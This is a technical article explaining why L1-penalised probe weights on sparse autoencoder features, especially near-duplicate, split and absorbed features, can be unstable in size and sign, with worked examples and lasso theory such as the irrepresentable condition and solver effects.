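# Why L1 probe weights on near-duplicate sparse autoencoder features are unstable in size and sign

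## What a signed weight on a sparse autoencoder feature means

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or word fragments. At each token, its internal state is a long list of numbers called the activation vector. Single entries in this vector are hard to interpret because one entry often responds to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separately trained network that rewrites the vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each direction stands for something a person can name. Each unit of the dictionary is called a feature. Researchers often then fit a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses the feature activations to predict a label, such as whether a comment is civil or a review is positive.

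The probe gives every feature a signed weight. When several features carry the same concept, the probe can put the weight on any of them, and the weight's sign can depend on the sample, the fitting procedure or the dictionary. The sign is then an unreliable guide to whether a feature is evidence for or against the label.

### From an activation vector to features

An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation vector *x* and computes one number per feature:

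$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

Each row of the matrix $W_{enc}$ works as a detector for one feature. The encoder multiplies the entries of *x* by the entries of that row, adds up the products and adds a constant. The function σ then sets most of the results to zero. In the simplest version, called ReLU, it replaces every negative number with zero and leaves positive numbers alone. The decoder runs the other way:

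$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

Each feature has one column of $W_{dec}$, called its decoder direction. The SAE rebuilds *x* by scaling each direction by its feature's activation and summing the results. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes dictionaries with far more columns than *x* has entries. Training rewards the SAE for rebuilding *x* accurately while keeping only a few activations above zero on any one input.

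*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) treats each SAE activation as the magnitude or importance of its feature and assumes that it is never negative. This is part of why the sign of a weight on an SAE feature looks easy to interpret. A positive weight raises the prediction when the feature is active and does nothing when the activation is zero, whereas a positive weight on a raw neuron can also lower the prediction, because the neuron's activation can be negative.

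A feature is only a column of numbers. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish it from a concept, which they define as a qualitative characteristic that an input may or may not have, described in ordinary language. They call a feature interpretable when its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. A feature's name doesn't establish that it meets this standard, which has to be tested empirically.

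### How a probe combines them

A logistic probe adds up weighted activations to get the log-odds of the label, the logarithm of the probability that the label holds divided by the probability that it doesn't:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2 + \dots + w_m z_m$$

Take an invented probe that predicts whether a public comment is civil. It has an intercept of −0.8 and three features: one for thanks (weight +2.5), one for formal address such as "Madam Chair" (weight −0.6), and one for insults (weight −1.5). On some comment the thanks feature has an activation of 0.8, formal address has 0.5 and the insult feature is silent. The log-odds are

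−0.8 + (2.5 × 0.8) + (−0.6 × 0.5) + (−1.5 × 0) = 0.9

which corresponds to a probability of about 71%. Now raise formal address from 0.5 to 1.5 and leave everything else alone. The log-odds fall by 0.6, to 0.3, and the probability drops to about 57%.

That is all the weight of −0.6 means: one more unit of formal address, with the thanks and insult activations held fixed, lowers the predicted log-odds by 0.6. A positive weight means the same thing in the other direction. (The sum needs one number per feature for each text, while a language model produces a vector for every token. Some researchers take the last token; others, like Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, train the SAE on embeddings, which represent a whole text by a single vector.)

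People usually want a feature's weight to tell them how a concept relates to the target. Movva and colleagues select features that predict a target, such as clicks on a headline, then have a language model describe each feature in words. Each description becomes a hypothesis about what drives the target. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) gives the lasso, a regression with an L1 penalty, as an example of a model that can select the features. A positive weight on a feature doesn't imply that texts with that concept get more clicks, though it's easy to read it that way.

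### Conditional, marginal and causal

A table of 200 invented comments illustrates the gap. The insult feature never fires on them, and the other two features each fire at strength 1 or not at all.

| Thanks | Formal address | Comments | Civil |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | 80 | 60 (75%) |
| active | silent | 20 | 17 (85%) |
| silent | active | 20 | 4 (20%) |
| silent | silent | 80 | 24 (30%) |

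Of the 100 comments with formal address, 64 are civil, compared with 41 of the 100 without it. The formal-address feature has a mean activation of 0.61 in civil comments and 0.38 in uncivil ones. The difference between these means is the marginal association, which is positive. But among comments with thanks, 75% of those with formal address are civil, compared with 85% of those without it. Among comments without thanks, the figures are 20% and 30%. This negative relationship is the conditional association, and an unpenalized logistic probe fitted to the table gives formal address a weight of about −0.6. Both associations are correct, and the marginal one is positive because formal address tends to occur with thanks, which is more common in civil comments.

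The same thing happens with real data. *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models*, a tutorial for the Python library scikit-learn, fits a linear model to the wages of workers in a 1985 US survey. Wages rise with age when plotted against age alone, but the coefficient on age is negative in the fitted model, which also includes experience and education. That coefficient compares older workers with younger ones who have the same experience, which is an unusual comparison because age and experience are strongly correlated. When the tutorial refits the model on different parts of the data, the coefficients on age and experience sometimes swap signs.

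A feature can also earn a weight without having any marginal association at all. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, call such features suppressors, and their everyday case is a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Blood pressure has a baseline that shifts with age, so a good model corrects for age, and age gets a non-zero weight despite being useless as a predictor by itself. The algebra is short. In the two-feature model of *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, the first feature mixes a signal *s*, which is also the label, with a distractor *r*, and the second feature contains only the distractor:

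$$x_1 = a s + d r, \qquad x_2 = e r$$

Dividing $x_1$ by $a$ and subtracting $\frac{d}{ae}x_2$ recovers the label exactly. The second feature therefore gets the weight $-d/(ae)$, which is negative whenever all three constants are positive, even though $x_2$ by itself is no evidence about the label. Haufe and colleagues add that sparsity doesn't rule out such weights.

Some pipelines use both associations. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) first keep the 16 to 256 features whose mean activation differs most between the two classes, then fit an L1-penalised logistic probe to those features and rank them by coefficient size. Both steps use absolute values, so a feature could have a positive difference in mean activation but a negative coefficient and still rank highly, and the ranking would not show that the signs conflict.

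Peng and colleagues point out that once someone has described a feature in words, they can label the texts for that concept directly and check whether it goes with the outcome. This catches a badly named or unreliable feature. But checking one concept at a time measures only the marginal association. In the comments above, this check would show that formal address goes with civility, and a reader might mistakenly conclude that the probe was wrong.

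Neither association is a causal effect, and SAE features raise two causal questions that can be confused. The first is about the world, such as whether adding formal address to a comment would make people judge it more civil. Feldman and colleagues use their probe to find candidate features for that question. They choose among the candidates by hand, generate texts with the feature turned up or down, and leave estimating the effect to a separate step. The second question is whether the language model uses the feature. Researchers test this by ablation, which means setting the feature's activation to zero inside the model and measuring how its output changes. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, grade claims about features by strength and place a successful probe near the bottom of the scale. A claim near the top needs an intervention and a measured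 change in behaviour.

### Two L1 penalties, and why scale matters

An L1 penalty is a loss term proportional to a sum of absolute values. The same project can use two L1 penalties for different purposes.

The first belongs to SAE training. In the version that Peng and colleagues describe, the training loss is

$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

where the second term is the sum of the activations on one input. It makes few features fire *per input*, and it involves no labels. Many SAEs don't use it: a TopK SAE simply keeps the *k* largest activations and zeroes the rest.

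The second L1 penalty applies to the probe's weights. Fitting the probe minimises the prediction error on the labels plus λ times the sum of the absolute weights. This leaves few features with a non-zero weight across the whole dataset, whatever kind of SAE produced them. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) uses both penalties, with a coefficient of 0.00003 on activations when training small demonstration SAEs and 0.01 on weights when fitting logistic probes to find the most useful features. The two coefficients are unrelated. The "L1 weights" of an SAE probe always come from the second penalty, which can keep one near-duplicate feature and drop another.

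The L1 penalty depends on the units of the features. Suppose two features fire on the same texts, one at strength 10 and the other at strength 1. To add 2 to the log-odds, the first needs a weight of 0.2 and the second a weight of 2. The predictions are identical, but the penalty is ten times larger for the second, so the fit favours the feature with larger activations. The usual fix, which Feldman and colleagues use, is to standardise each feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Each weight then measures the effect of a change of one standard deviation rather than one unit of activation.

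Standardising features also affects which ones the lasso selects. Larsson and Wallin (2025), in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, fitted the lasso to four ordinary datasets twice, once with standardised features and once with each feature divided by its largest absolute value. In one dataset, the five features with the largest coefficients under the first scheme all had coefficients of exactly zero under the second.

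They also worked out what happens to on/off features that are rarely on. If a feature is active on a share *q* of the data, *n* is the number of observations, β is the true coefficient and *s* is the number used to scale the feature, the noiseless lasso subtracts its penalty from a signal of size

$$\frac{|\beta|\, n\, (q - q^2)}{s}$$

and returns zero if nothing is left. With no scaling (*s* = 1), a feature active on 1% of the data has a signal about 25 times weaker than an equally informative feature active on half of it. Standardising shrinks the gap to about five times. Dividing by the variance removes it, at the price of noisier estimates. The derivation assumes ordinary regression and uncorrelated features, though Larsson and Wallin report that the pattern holds much more widely in their experiments. SAE features are silent on most inputs by design, so a zero weight on a rare feature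 may say more about how often it fires than about whether it matters.

### Three ways for features to share a concept

So far each concept has had one feature, but this is often not true in trained dictionaries. People tend to call three arrangements "redundant features", though they affect a probe quite differently.

*Near-duplicates* are features that fire on almost the same inputs, so their activations are highly correlated. Similarly, either of two thermometers hanging side by side is enough to predict whether the heating is on, and their readings give almost no basis for crediting one over the other.

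A *split* concept is spread over features that fire on different inputs. Similarly, a shop might have one visitor counter at the front door and another at the back. Each visitor trips one counter, so the two counts needn't rise together, and only their sum gives the number of visitors. Chanin and colleagues give the example of one feature for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". Features can also split by specific token, with one firing for gratitude on the word "thanks" and another on "grateful". Unlike the thermometers, these features can't replace each other, since dropping one loses the cases that only it covered.

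*Absorption* occurs when the feature for a specific concept (the child) fires in place of the feature for a more general concept that it always implies (the parent). In an example from Chanin and colleagues, the parent feature fires on tokens that start with "s" but not on "short". A feature for the word "short" fires instead, and its decoder direction contains the "starts with s" direction as well as its own. The parent's label is therefore nearly right, but its exceptions are hard to guess from the label, and the child carries both concepts.

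A single dictionary can contain all three, and a probe's weights don't show which features have which relation. When these relations are present, which parts of a fitted probe can a reader trust: its predictions, which features have non-zero weights, the sizes of those weights, their signs, or only the total contribution of related features?

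## Mathematical results on L1 weights for near-duplicate features

### Exact duplicates

Suppose that a dictionary contains the thanks feature from the invented civility probe twice, and that both copies have the same activation *z* on every text. Together they add

$$w_1 z + w_2 z = (w_1 + w_2)\,z$$

to the log-odds. The predictions, and therefore the prediction error, depend only on the sum of the two weights. If the best sum is 0.4, then the weights could be (0.4, 0), (0.2, 0.2) or (0.1, 0.3). All three pairs also have the same L1 penalty, 0.4λ, so no amount of data can favour one of them over the others.

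The pair (0.5, −0.1) also gives the same predictions, but its penalty is 0.6λ. Any pair with opposite signs has a larger penalty than a same-sign pair with the same sum. Without a penalty, (0.5, −0.1) and (100.4, −100) would fit the data as well as (0.4, 0). The L1 penalty therefore rules out opposite signs for exact duplicates, but it does not determine how the total weight is split between them.

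### Why two solutions never disagree about a sign

Tibshirani (2012), in *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness*, proved a similar result for any set of features. If two sets of weights both minimise the same L1-penalised loss on the same data, with the same λ above zero, then no feature has a positive weight in one set and a negative weight in the other. A feature's weight can still be zero in one set and non-zero in the other.

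The first step of the proof is that both sets of weights give the same predictions. If they didn't, averaging the two sets would give a prediction error below the mean of their errors, because squared error is strictly convex in the predictions. The penalty would be no higher than the mean of their penalties. The averaged weights would then have a lower total of error and penalty than either solution, which is impossible if both are minimisers.

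The rest follows from a balance that holds at any minimum. For a feature with a non-zero weight,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i z_{ij}\,(y_i - \hat y_i) = \lambda\,\mathrm{sign}(w_j)$$

where the sum runs over *n* texts and $y_i - \hat y_i$ is the residual, the error that the probe still makes on text *i*. The left side is the feature's covariance with the residuals (for centred features), and it measures how fast the prediction error would fall if the weight grew. The right side is how fast the penalty would rise. Because all solutions give the same predictions, they have the same residuals, and the left side is one fixed number for each feature. It can't equal +λ in one solution and −λ in another.

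Tibshirani gives an example with five observations and ten features, in which the fourth feature is the average of the second and third. He sets the label to minus the first feature plus the second and third. Two algorithms, run on these data with the same penalty, give the fourth feature weights of 0.497 and 0. He then computes the smallest and largest weight that each feature has in any solution:

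| Feature | Smallest weight | Largest weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.893 | −0.893 |
| 2 | 0.246 | 0.869 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.623 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.247 |

The other six features always get zero. No range crosses zero, as the theorem requires, and the weights on features 2, 3 and 4 add up to about 1.49 in every solution. Yet feature 4, which Tibshirani didn't use to construct the label, can get the largest weight. He calls features 3 and 4 "dispensable" because each has a zero weight in some solution, but no solution gives both of them zero.

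Tibshirani also shows that ties like this have probability zero if the features follow a continuous distribution. SAE activations don't, since they are exactly zero on most texts. For example, two rare features might both fire on the same text and on no others in the sample. Standardising them makes them identical, however strongly each one fired, which creates a tie in the lasso.

When the activations of near-duplicate features differ slightly, the L1 problem usually has a single solution. The same-sign theorem does not help in this case because it compares solutions on the same data, whereas the unique solution can change greatly from one sample to the next.

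### Two correlated features

The case of two features is simple enough to solve by hand. Take two standardised features with correlation *r*, and let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be their covariances with a centred label. With squared error, the probe minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{mean}\,(y - w_1 z_1 - w_2 z_2)^2 + \lambda\,(|w_1| + |w_2|)$$

Multiplying out the square gives, apart from a constant,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(w_1^2 + w_2^2 + 2r\,w_1 w_2) - c_1 w_1 - c_2 w_2 + \lambda\,(|w_1| + |w_2|)$$

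so the data affect the weights only through *r*, $c_1$ and $c_2$.

Suppose that both covariances are positive and that $c_1$ is the larger of the two and exceeds λ. If the probe uses only the first feature, its best weight is $c_1 - \lambda$. The second feature then has a covariance of $c_2 - r(c_1 - \lambda)$ with the residuals. Its weight stays at zero if this number lies between −λ and λ. It becomes positive if the number is above λ, which is the same as $c_2 - r c_1 > \lambda(1 - r)$. It becomes negative only if the number is below −λ, or

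$$r\,c_1 - c_2 > \lambda\,(1 + r)$$

When both weights are positive, solving the two balance equations gives

$$w_1 + w_2 = \frac{c_1 + c_2 - 2\lambda}{1 + r}, \qquad w_1 - w_2 = \frac{c_1 - c_2}{1 - r}$$

The penalty λ appears in the sum but not in the difference, so it shrinks the pair's combined contribution but does not stabilize how that contribution is split between the two features. At *r* = 0.95, the second formula multiplies any difference between the covariances by 20.

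The table gives some solutions for *r* = 0.95, with sums calculated before rounding.

| λ | $(c_1, c_2)$ | $(w_1, w_2)$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.50, 0.49) | (0.303, 0.103) | 0.405 |
| 0.1 | (0.49, 0.51) | (0.005, 0.405) | 0.410 |
| 0.1 | (0.50, 0.45) | (0.400, 0) | 0.400 |
| 0.01 | (0.50, 0.45) | (0.544, −0.056) | 0.487 |
| 0.01 | (0.45, 0.50) | (−0.056, 0.544) | 0.487 |

Between the first two rows, one covariance falls by 0.01 and the other rises by 0.02. The first feature's weight drops from three times the second's to almost zero, while the sum of the two weights barely changes. Someone who read the weights as measures of importance would draw opposite conclusions from the two rows about which feature matters more.

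Changes of this size are ordinary sampling noise. Suppose that the activations are fixed and the labels contain independent noise with variance σ². As long as both weights stay positive, their difference and their sum have standard deviations of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n(1 - r)}} \quad\text{and}\quad \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n(1 + r)}}$$

With 250 texts, σ = 1 and *r* = 0.95, the standard deviation is 0.40 for the difference between the two weights and 0.064 for their sum. In practice, a change of 0.40 in the difference would often push one weight to zero, where the formula stops applying. More data helps, but the difference needs 39 times as many texts as the sum to reach the same standard deviation, and 199 times as many at *r* = 0.99.

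### How signs reverse

The last two rows of the table contain a negative weight, even though both features have a positive covariance with the label. The weight is negative because $r c_1 - c_2$ is 0.025, which is more than λ(1 + *r*) = 0.0195. Swapping the covariances swaps the signs of the two weights. At λ = 0.1 the threshold rises to 0.195, and the negative weight disappears. For these covariances, any penalty above about 0.013 removes it.

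If 0.50 and 0.45 were the true covariances, the negative weight would be a correct conditional association, like the one for formal address in the table of 200 comments. But the same gap can arise by chance when the true covariances are equal. Suppose two features each have a true weight of +0.26 and a true covariance of 0.5 with the label, and *r* is still 0.95. In samples of 100 texts with label noise of variance 1, one of the two features gets a negative weight about 15% of the time at λ = 0.01, and almost never at λ = 0.1.

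Closer duplicates are actually safer in this respect. The quantity $r c_1 - c_2$ is minus the covariance between the label and $z_2 - r z_1$, the part of the second feature that the first doesn't predict. This part has a variance of only 1 − *r*². A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so if the label has a standard deviation of 1, a negative weight is possible only when

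$$\lambda < \sqrt{\frac{1 - r}{1 + r}}$$

The limit on λ is 0.16 at *r* = 0.95 and 0.07 at *r* = 0.99. At λ = 0.01, a two-feature probe can't give opposite signs to features whose correlation is above about 0.9998. Sign reversals are a problem when features are similar but distinguishable and the penalty is weak. For almost perfect duplicates, only the sizes of the weights are uncertain.

With two features and fixed data, changing the penalty can make a negative weight appear or disappear, but it can't turn a positive weight into a negative one. This is because the second weight, whenever it isn't zero, has the sign of $c_2 - r c_1$, which doesn't depend on λ. Three features are enough for a full reversal. Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, use a design with two independent features and a third that overlaps with both:

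$$z_3 = \tfrac{2}{3} z_1 + \tfrac{2}{3} z_2 + \tfrac{1}{3} e$$

where *e* is independent noise and everything has variance 1. Now let the label be $2z_1 + 3z_2 - 0.5z_3$, and assume unlimited data. At λ = 0.5, the lasso weights are (0.5, 1.5, 1.0). At λ = 0.1, the third weight is zero. At λ = 0.01, the weights are (1.85, 2.85, −0.29). Under a strong penalty, the third feature is a cheap substitute for the other two, so its weight is positive. Once the penalty is weak enough for the other two to carry their own signal, the third weight moves towards its true value of −0.5. Crossings like this are common enough in principle that Tibshirani's algorithm for tracing the weights as λ falls checks for one at every step.

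Adding or removing a feature can also reverse the sign of another feature's weight. In the two-feature case with λ = 0.01, the feature with a covariance of 0.45 has a weight of +0.44 when it is alone in the probe and −0.056 when its near-duplicate is included. Retraining an SAE with a different dictionary changes the competing features in this way. The weights on an absorbed parent and child can also change sign, although the two features rarely fire together.

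### From squared error to logistic loss

Most SAE probes use logistic regression, which has no closed-form solution for the weights. The argument about exact duplicates still holds because the log-odds depend on the duplicates' weights only through their sum. The same-sign theorem also applies, because Tibshirani's proof requires a loss that is differentiable and strictly convex in the predictions, and logistic loss is both when the predictions are log-odds.

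The solution's uniqueness is a little less settled for wider families of penalties. Ali and Tibshirani (2018), in *The Generalized Lasso Problem and Uniqueness*, studied penalties on combinations of weights, such as the differences between neighbouring weights. For logistic loss, their proof excludes a set of labels with measure zero. Such a set can normally be ignored, but yes/no labels are discrete and could in principle fall in it. They consider uniqueness likely even then and leave the proof to future work. The ordinary L1 penalty doesn't have this gap if the activations are continuous, because Tibshirani's earlier condition concerns only the features.

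The test for a negative weight survives in a slightly different form. Fit the logistic probe with the first feature alone, and let $p_i$ be its predicted probability for text *i*. When the second feature joins, its weight will be negative if

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i z_{i2}\,(y_i - p_i) < -\lambda$$

and positive if the left side is above λ. For squared error, this is the same condition as before.

In logistic regression, the correlation between the features has to be measured with a weight on each text. Near the solution, logistic loss behaves like a squared error in which text $i$ has a weight of $p_i(1 - p_i)$, where $p_i$ is its predicted probability. A text with a predicted probability of 50% has a weight of 0.25, compared with 0.0475 for one at 95%. If two features differ only on texts that the probe already classifies with confidence, their ordinary correlation could be moderate, but they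 would act as near-duplicates in the logistic fit. The same mechanism therefore applies to logistic regression, but the numbers in the table above don't, because the weights on the texts depend on the fitted probe.

### When the lasso recovers the true signs

Zhao and Yu studied when the lasso is sign consistent. A method is sign consistent if the probability that every estimated weight has the correct sign, counting zero as a sign, approaches 1 as the sample grows. Zhao and Yu assume a linear model in which some features are relevant and the others have a true weight of exactly zero.

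The answer is what they call the irrepresentable condition. Let $C_{11}$ contain the covariances among the relevant features, $C_{21}$ the covariances between irrelevant and relevant features, and $\beta_1$ the true weights of the relevant ones. The condition is

$$\left|\,C_{21}\,C_{11}^{-1}\,\mathrm{sign}(\beta_1)\,\right| < 1$$

for every irrelevant feature. To check it for one of them, regress that feature on all the relevant features. Reverse the sign of each coefficient whose relevant feature has a negative true weight, then add the coefficients up. The total has to lie strictly between −1 and 1.

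The threshold of 1 comes from the balance equation. The L1 penalty shrinks the weights on the relevant features, which leaves some of those features' signal in the residuals. Each relevant feature then has a covariance of exactly ±λ with the residuals. An irrelevant feature that resembles the relevant ones also covaries with this remaining signal. Apart from sampling noise, its covariance with the residuals is λ times the total. If the total exceeds 1, the covariance exceeds λ, and the irrelevant feature gets a non-zero weight.

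Zhao and Yu prove that, for a fixed number of features, the condition is necessary for sign consistency, and that a slightly stronger version, in which the total stays a fixed distance below 1, is sufficient.

A near-duplicate brings the total close to its limit of 1. Suppose that one relevant feature has an irrelevant near-duplicate with a correlation of 0.95. If no other feature is relevant, the total is 0.95 and the condition holds. Zhao and Yu show that the condition always holds with only one relevant feature, or only two features altogether, provided the correlation stays below 1 by at least a fixed amount. But the margin here is just 0.05, so the sample has to be large enough to keep the effect of noise below that.

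Suppose a second relevant feature is uncorrelated with the first and has a correlation of 0.1 with the near-duplicate. If both relevant features have positive true weights, the total is 0.95 + 0.1 = 1.05. The condition fails, and the probability of recovering all the signs doesn't approach 1 as the sample grows, whatever the penalty strength. If the second true weight were negative, the total would be 0.85 and the condition would hold. It's hard to know in advance which case applies, because the condition depends on the true signs, which the probe is supposed to discover. When both near-duplicates are relevant, the problem comes from $C_{11}^{-1}$, which has very large entries if relevant features are highly correlated.

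Zhao and Yu's three-feature design fails by a wider margin. They generated 1,000 observations with true weights of 2, 3 and 0, which make the total 4/3. The lasso selected the irrelevant third feature first and never returned its weight to zero. When they changed the first weight to −2, the total became zero, and a suitable penalty gave the third feature a weight of exactly zero.

They also checked how often the condition holds when the covariances are random. With 8 features, one of them relevant, it held in all 1,000 draws. With 256 features, it held in 19.5% of draws when 32 were relevant and in none when 64 were. In a separate simulation with 32 features, the lasso almost always recovered the correct signs for some value of λ when the total was below about 0.8, but rarely did when it was above about 1.3. Random covariances aren't a model of SAE features, but the trend suggests the condition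 is unlikely to hold for a dictionary with thousands of them.

Low pairwise correlations don't guarantee that the condition holds either, because several small coefficients can add up to more than 1. *Specification LASSO and a Flexible Characteristics-Based Asset Pricing Model* (2026) makes this point about 102 firm characteristics. Their 5,151 pairwise correlations average 0.008, but this low average doesn't verify the condition, which depends on the whole correlation structure.

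*Factor-Augmented Regularized Model for Hazard Regression* (2022) generalizes the condition to other losses, including logistic loss, by replacing the covariances with the curvature of the loss. For a logistic probe, this curvature is the covariances weighted by $p_i(1 - p_i)$. The paper notes that high correlations can easily violate this version too.

*Lasso-type recovery of sparse representations for high-dimensional data* (2008) shows that when the condition fails but weaker assumptions hold, the lasso still keeps the relevant features and adds a limited number of irrelevant ones. Its estimated weights also converge to the true weights in squared distance. Both results allow a small spurious weight with a misleading sign.

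A more basic difficulty in applying this theory to SAE features is that near-duplicates may not divide into relevant and irrelevant ones. In *Bad estimation, good prediction*, Bratsberg, Thoresen and Goeman (2025) study a model that seems closer to the SAE case. In their model, a few hidden variables drive both the label and many noisy features. The best linear predictor then spreads its weight over many features, so a sparse set of weights can't be a good estimate of it.

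The lasso can still predict well in this model, and Bratsberg and colleagues prove a favourable bound on its prediction error even as the number of features grows. They also reran an older simulation with six features, three for each of two hidden variables. The lasso had a lower prediction error than the elastic net, a variant that also penalises squared weights, but its weights were further from the best ones. High accuracy on new texts is therefore very weak evidence that the individual weights of an SAE probe are right.

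### Which of two equally good features enters first

The two-feature formula shows that whether the lasso keeps one or both of two correlated features depends on their correlation, *r*, and the sample size. In one example, two equally informative features each have a true covariance of 0.5 with the label, the penalty is 0.1 and the label noise has variance 1. With 250 texts, the lasso gives both features a positive weight in about two thirds of samples if *r* is 0.95, but in only about 11% if *r* is 0.999. With 1,000 texts and *r* = 0.95, it keeps both in about 95% of samples.

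Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, point out that many papers had repeated the claim without proving it. To put it in a provable form, they studied the order in which features get non-zero weights as the penalty is gradually lowered from a value large enough to make every weight zero. Features get non-zero weights one at a time, and this sequence of solutions is called the lasso path.

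Their Theorem 1 concerns a label that depends on a hidden signal *S* and one observed feature:

$$y = \beta S + z_3 + \varepsilon, \qquad z_1 = S + \zeta_1, \qquad z_2 = S + \zeta_2$$

The probe has access to $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$ but not to *S*. The first two features are equally good proxies for *S*, each with a little independent noise of its own. The theorem makes several further assumptions:

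- *S*, $z_3$ and all the noise terms are independent and Gaussian. *S* and $z_3$ have variance 1.
- The noise in the proxies has variance $10/\sqrt{n \log n}$, so their correlation approaches 1 as the sample grows.
- β lies in a narrow interval just above 1, which itself closes in on 1 as *n* grows. The hidden signal therefore matters slightly more than $z_3$.
- The fit uses squared error and rescales every feature to the same length.
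- The sample is large enough to satisfy two conditions on *n*.

Under these assumptions, the first two features to enter the path are $z_1$ and then $z_3$ with a probability of at least

$$\frac{1}{2} - K\,(\beta^2 + 1 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2)^{7/2}\,\frac{(\log n)^{3/2}}{n^{1/4}}$$

where *K* is a constant and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ is the variance of ε. The two proxies are statistically interchangeable, so $z_2$ followed by $z_3$ has exactly the same probability. As the sample grows, each order has a probability approaching one half. For penalties between the entry of the second and third features, the lasso almost always selects $z_3$ and just one of the proxies.

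The proxy with the larger sample covariance with the label enters first. The proxies are equally good, so which one enters first depends on noise. As its weight grows, the residuals contain less of the signal the two proxies share. The second proxy's covariance with the residuals therefore falls almost as fast as the first's, while that of $z_3$ hardly changes, so $z_3$ enters next. β can't be too large, because if the hidden signal were much stronger than $z_3$, the second proxy might enter before $z_3$.

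The theorem describes a limit, and its constants make it of little use for analyzing real probes. Even with no label noise, the conditions on *n* require more than 40,000 observations. The expression that multiplies *K* is still above 18 at a million observations, so the lower bound there is negative, and therefore uninformative, unless *K* is very small. Gaussian features are also a poor match for SAE activations. The symmetry argument is much more general, though. Whenever two features are interchangeable and the fitting procedure treats them alike, each is equally likely to enter first, which causes vote splitting in stability selection. The theorem doesn't predict sign reversals, because both proxies have the same positive relation to the label.

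### Effects of the solver and of scaling

The results so far describe exact minimisers of the loss, but a solver may return any one of several tied minimisers or stop before it reaches one. Coordinate descent, a common method, updates one weight at a time while holding the others fixed. Suppose that two exact duplicates both have a covariance of 0.5 with the label, and λ is 0.1. Starting from zero, the solver sets the first weight to 0.4. The second feature then has a covariance of 0.1 with the residuals, which does not exceed λ, so its weight stays at zero. The first feature in the list gets all the weight, and reversing the order of the columns would give it all to the other feature.

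A solver that starts from zero and updates all weights at once would change the duplicates equally and give each a weight of 0.2. The path algorithm that Tibshirani describes would give the same weights, since it picks the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. All of these answers minimise the objective.

Near-duplicate features have a single solution, but the order in which the solver updates them can still affect the weights if it stops early. In the first row of the two-feature table, the solution is (0.303, 0.103). After ten full passes of coordinate descent, the weights are (0.341, 0.066) if the solver updates the first feature first. If it starts with the second, they are (0.194, 0.217), so the second feature wrongly gets the larger weight.

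The sums are 0.407 and 0.411, close to the correct 0.405, and both runs have achieved more than 99% of the possible reduction in the loss. A stopping rule based on the loss could easily end the fit at this point. Each pass multiplies the remaining error in the weights by *r*², so halving it takes about 7 passes at *r* = 0.95 and about 35 at *r* = 0.99.

The L1 penalty favours features with larger activations, so rescaling a feature changes the problem. Making one of two exact duplicates just 1% larger breaks the tie and gives that feature all the weight. The effect is more gradual for near-duplicates. Making the second feature in the first row 10% larger changes the split from (0.303, 0.103) to (0.214, 0.196), with both weights measured per standard deviation.

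A feature that combines others can have an even larger advantage. In Tibshirani's example, the fourth feature was the average of two others, so putting weight on it gave the same penalty as splitting that weight equally between them. If it had been their sum, a weight of 1 on it would have replaced a weight of 1 on each of the others, with half the penalty.

Nouraie, Zhu and Muller (2025), in *A Stable Lasso*, use this sensitivity deliberately. They rank the features with a method that takes correlations into account, then multiply each feature's penalty by 1 − 1/rank. The top feature has no penalty, the second has half the usual penalty, and low-ranked features have nearly the full penalty. Lowering a feature's penalty has the same effect on selection as enlarging its activations, so the higher-ranked of two near-duplicates is more likely to be selected, and small changes in the data are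 less likely to reverse that choice. They report more stable selections in simulated and real data, but note that the accuracy of the selection still depends on the initial ranking.

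## Constructed examples of splitting, absorption and token-specific features

Near-duplicate features have unstable weights because their activations are highly correlated. The weights of split and absorbed features can be just as hard to interpret, even when the features are almost uncorrelated. Small invented examples help show why, because the set-up determines the correct predictions and only the weights need explaining.

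### Fragments that never fire together

Take a dictionary with no general gratitude feature. One feature fires on comments with the word "grateful" and another on comments with "thankful". Each has an activation of 1 on a share *p* of comments and 0 on the rest, and no comment contains both words. The product of the two activations is always zero, so their covariance is −*p*². Each has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), which gives a correlation of

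$$\frac{-p^2}{p(1-p)} = -\frac{p}{1-p}$$

At *p* = 0.01, the correlation is about −0.01, so a search for highly correlated pairs would miss these two features even though they are fragments of one concept.

Their weights are also nearly independent. Suppose 90% of comments with either word are civil, compared with 10% of the others. In an unpenalised logistic probe, each weight is the log-odds of civility on that feature's comments minus the log-odds on comments with neither word, or 2.20 − (−2.20) ≈ 4.39. Changing the "grateful" comments does not affect the weight on "thankful".

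Each fragment is rare, so its covariance with the residuals is small. An L1 penalty gives a feature zero weight unless that covariance exceeds λ. Before either word has a weight, the probe predicts the overall rate of civility, 11.6%, for every comment. Each fragment has a covariance of 0.01 × (0.9 − 0.116) = 0.0078 with the residuals, while a single feature that fired on both words would have 0.0157. A penalty of 0.01 therefore keeps the single feature but drops both fragments, although together they contain the same information. Standardising the features helps only partly. When a rare concept splits into *m* equal fragments, each has 1/*m* of the original signal without standardising, and about 1/√*m* with it.

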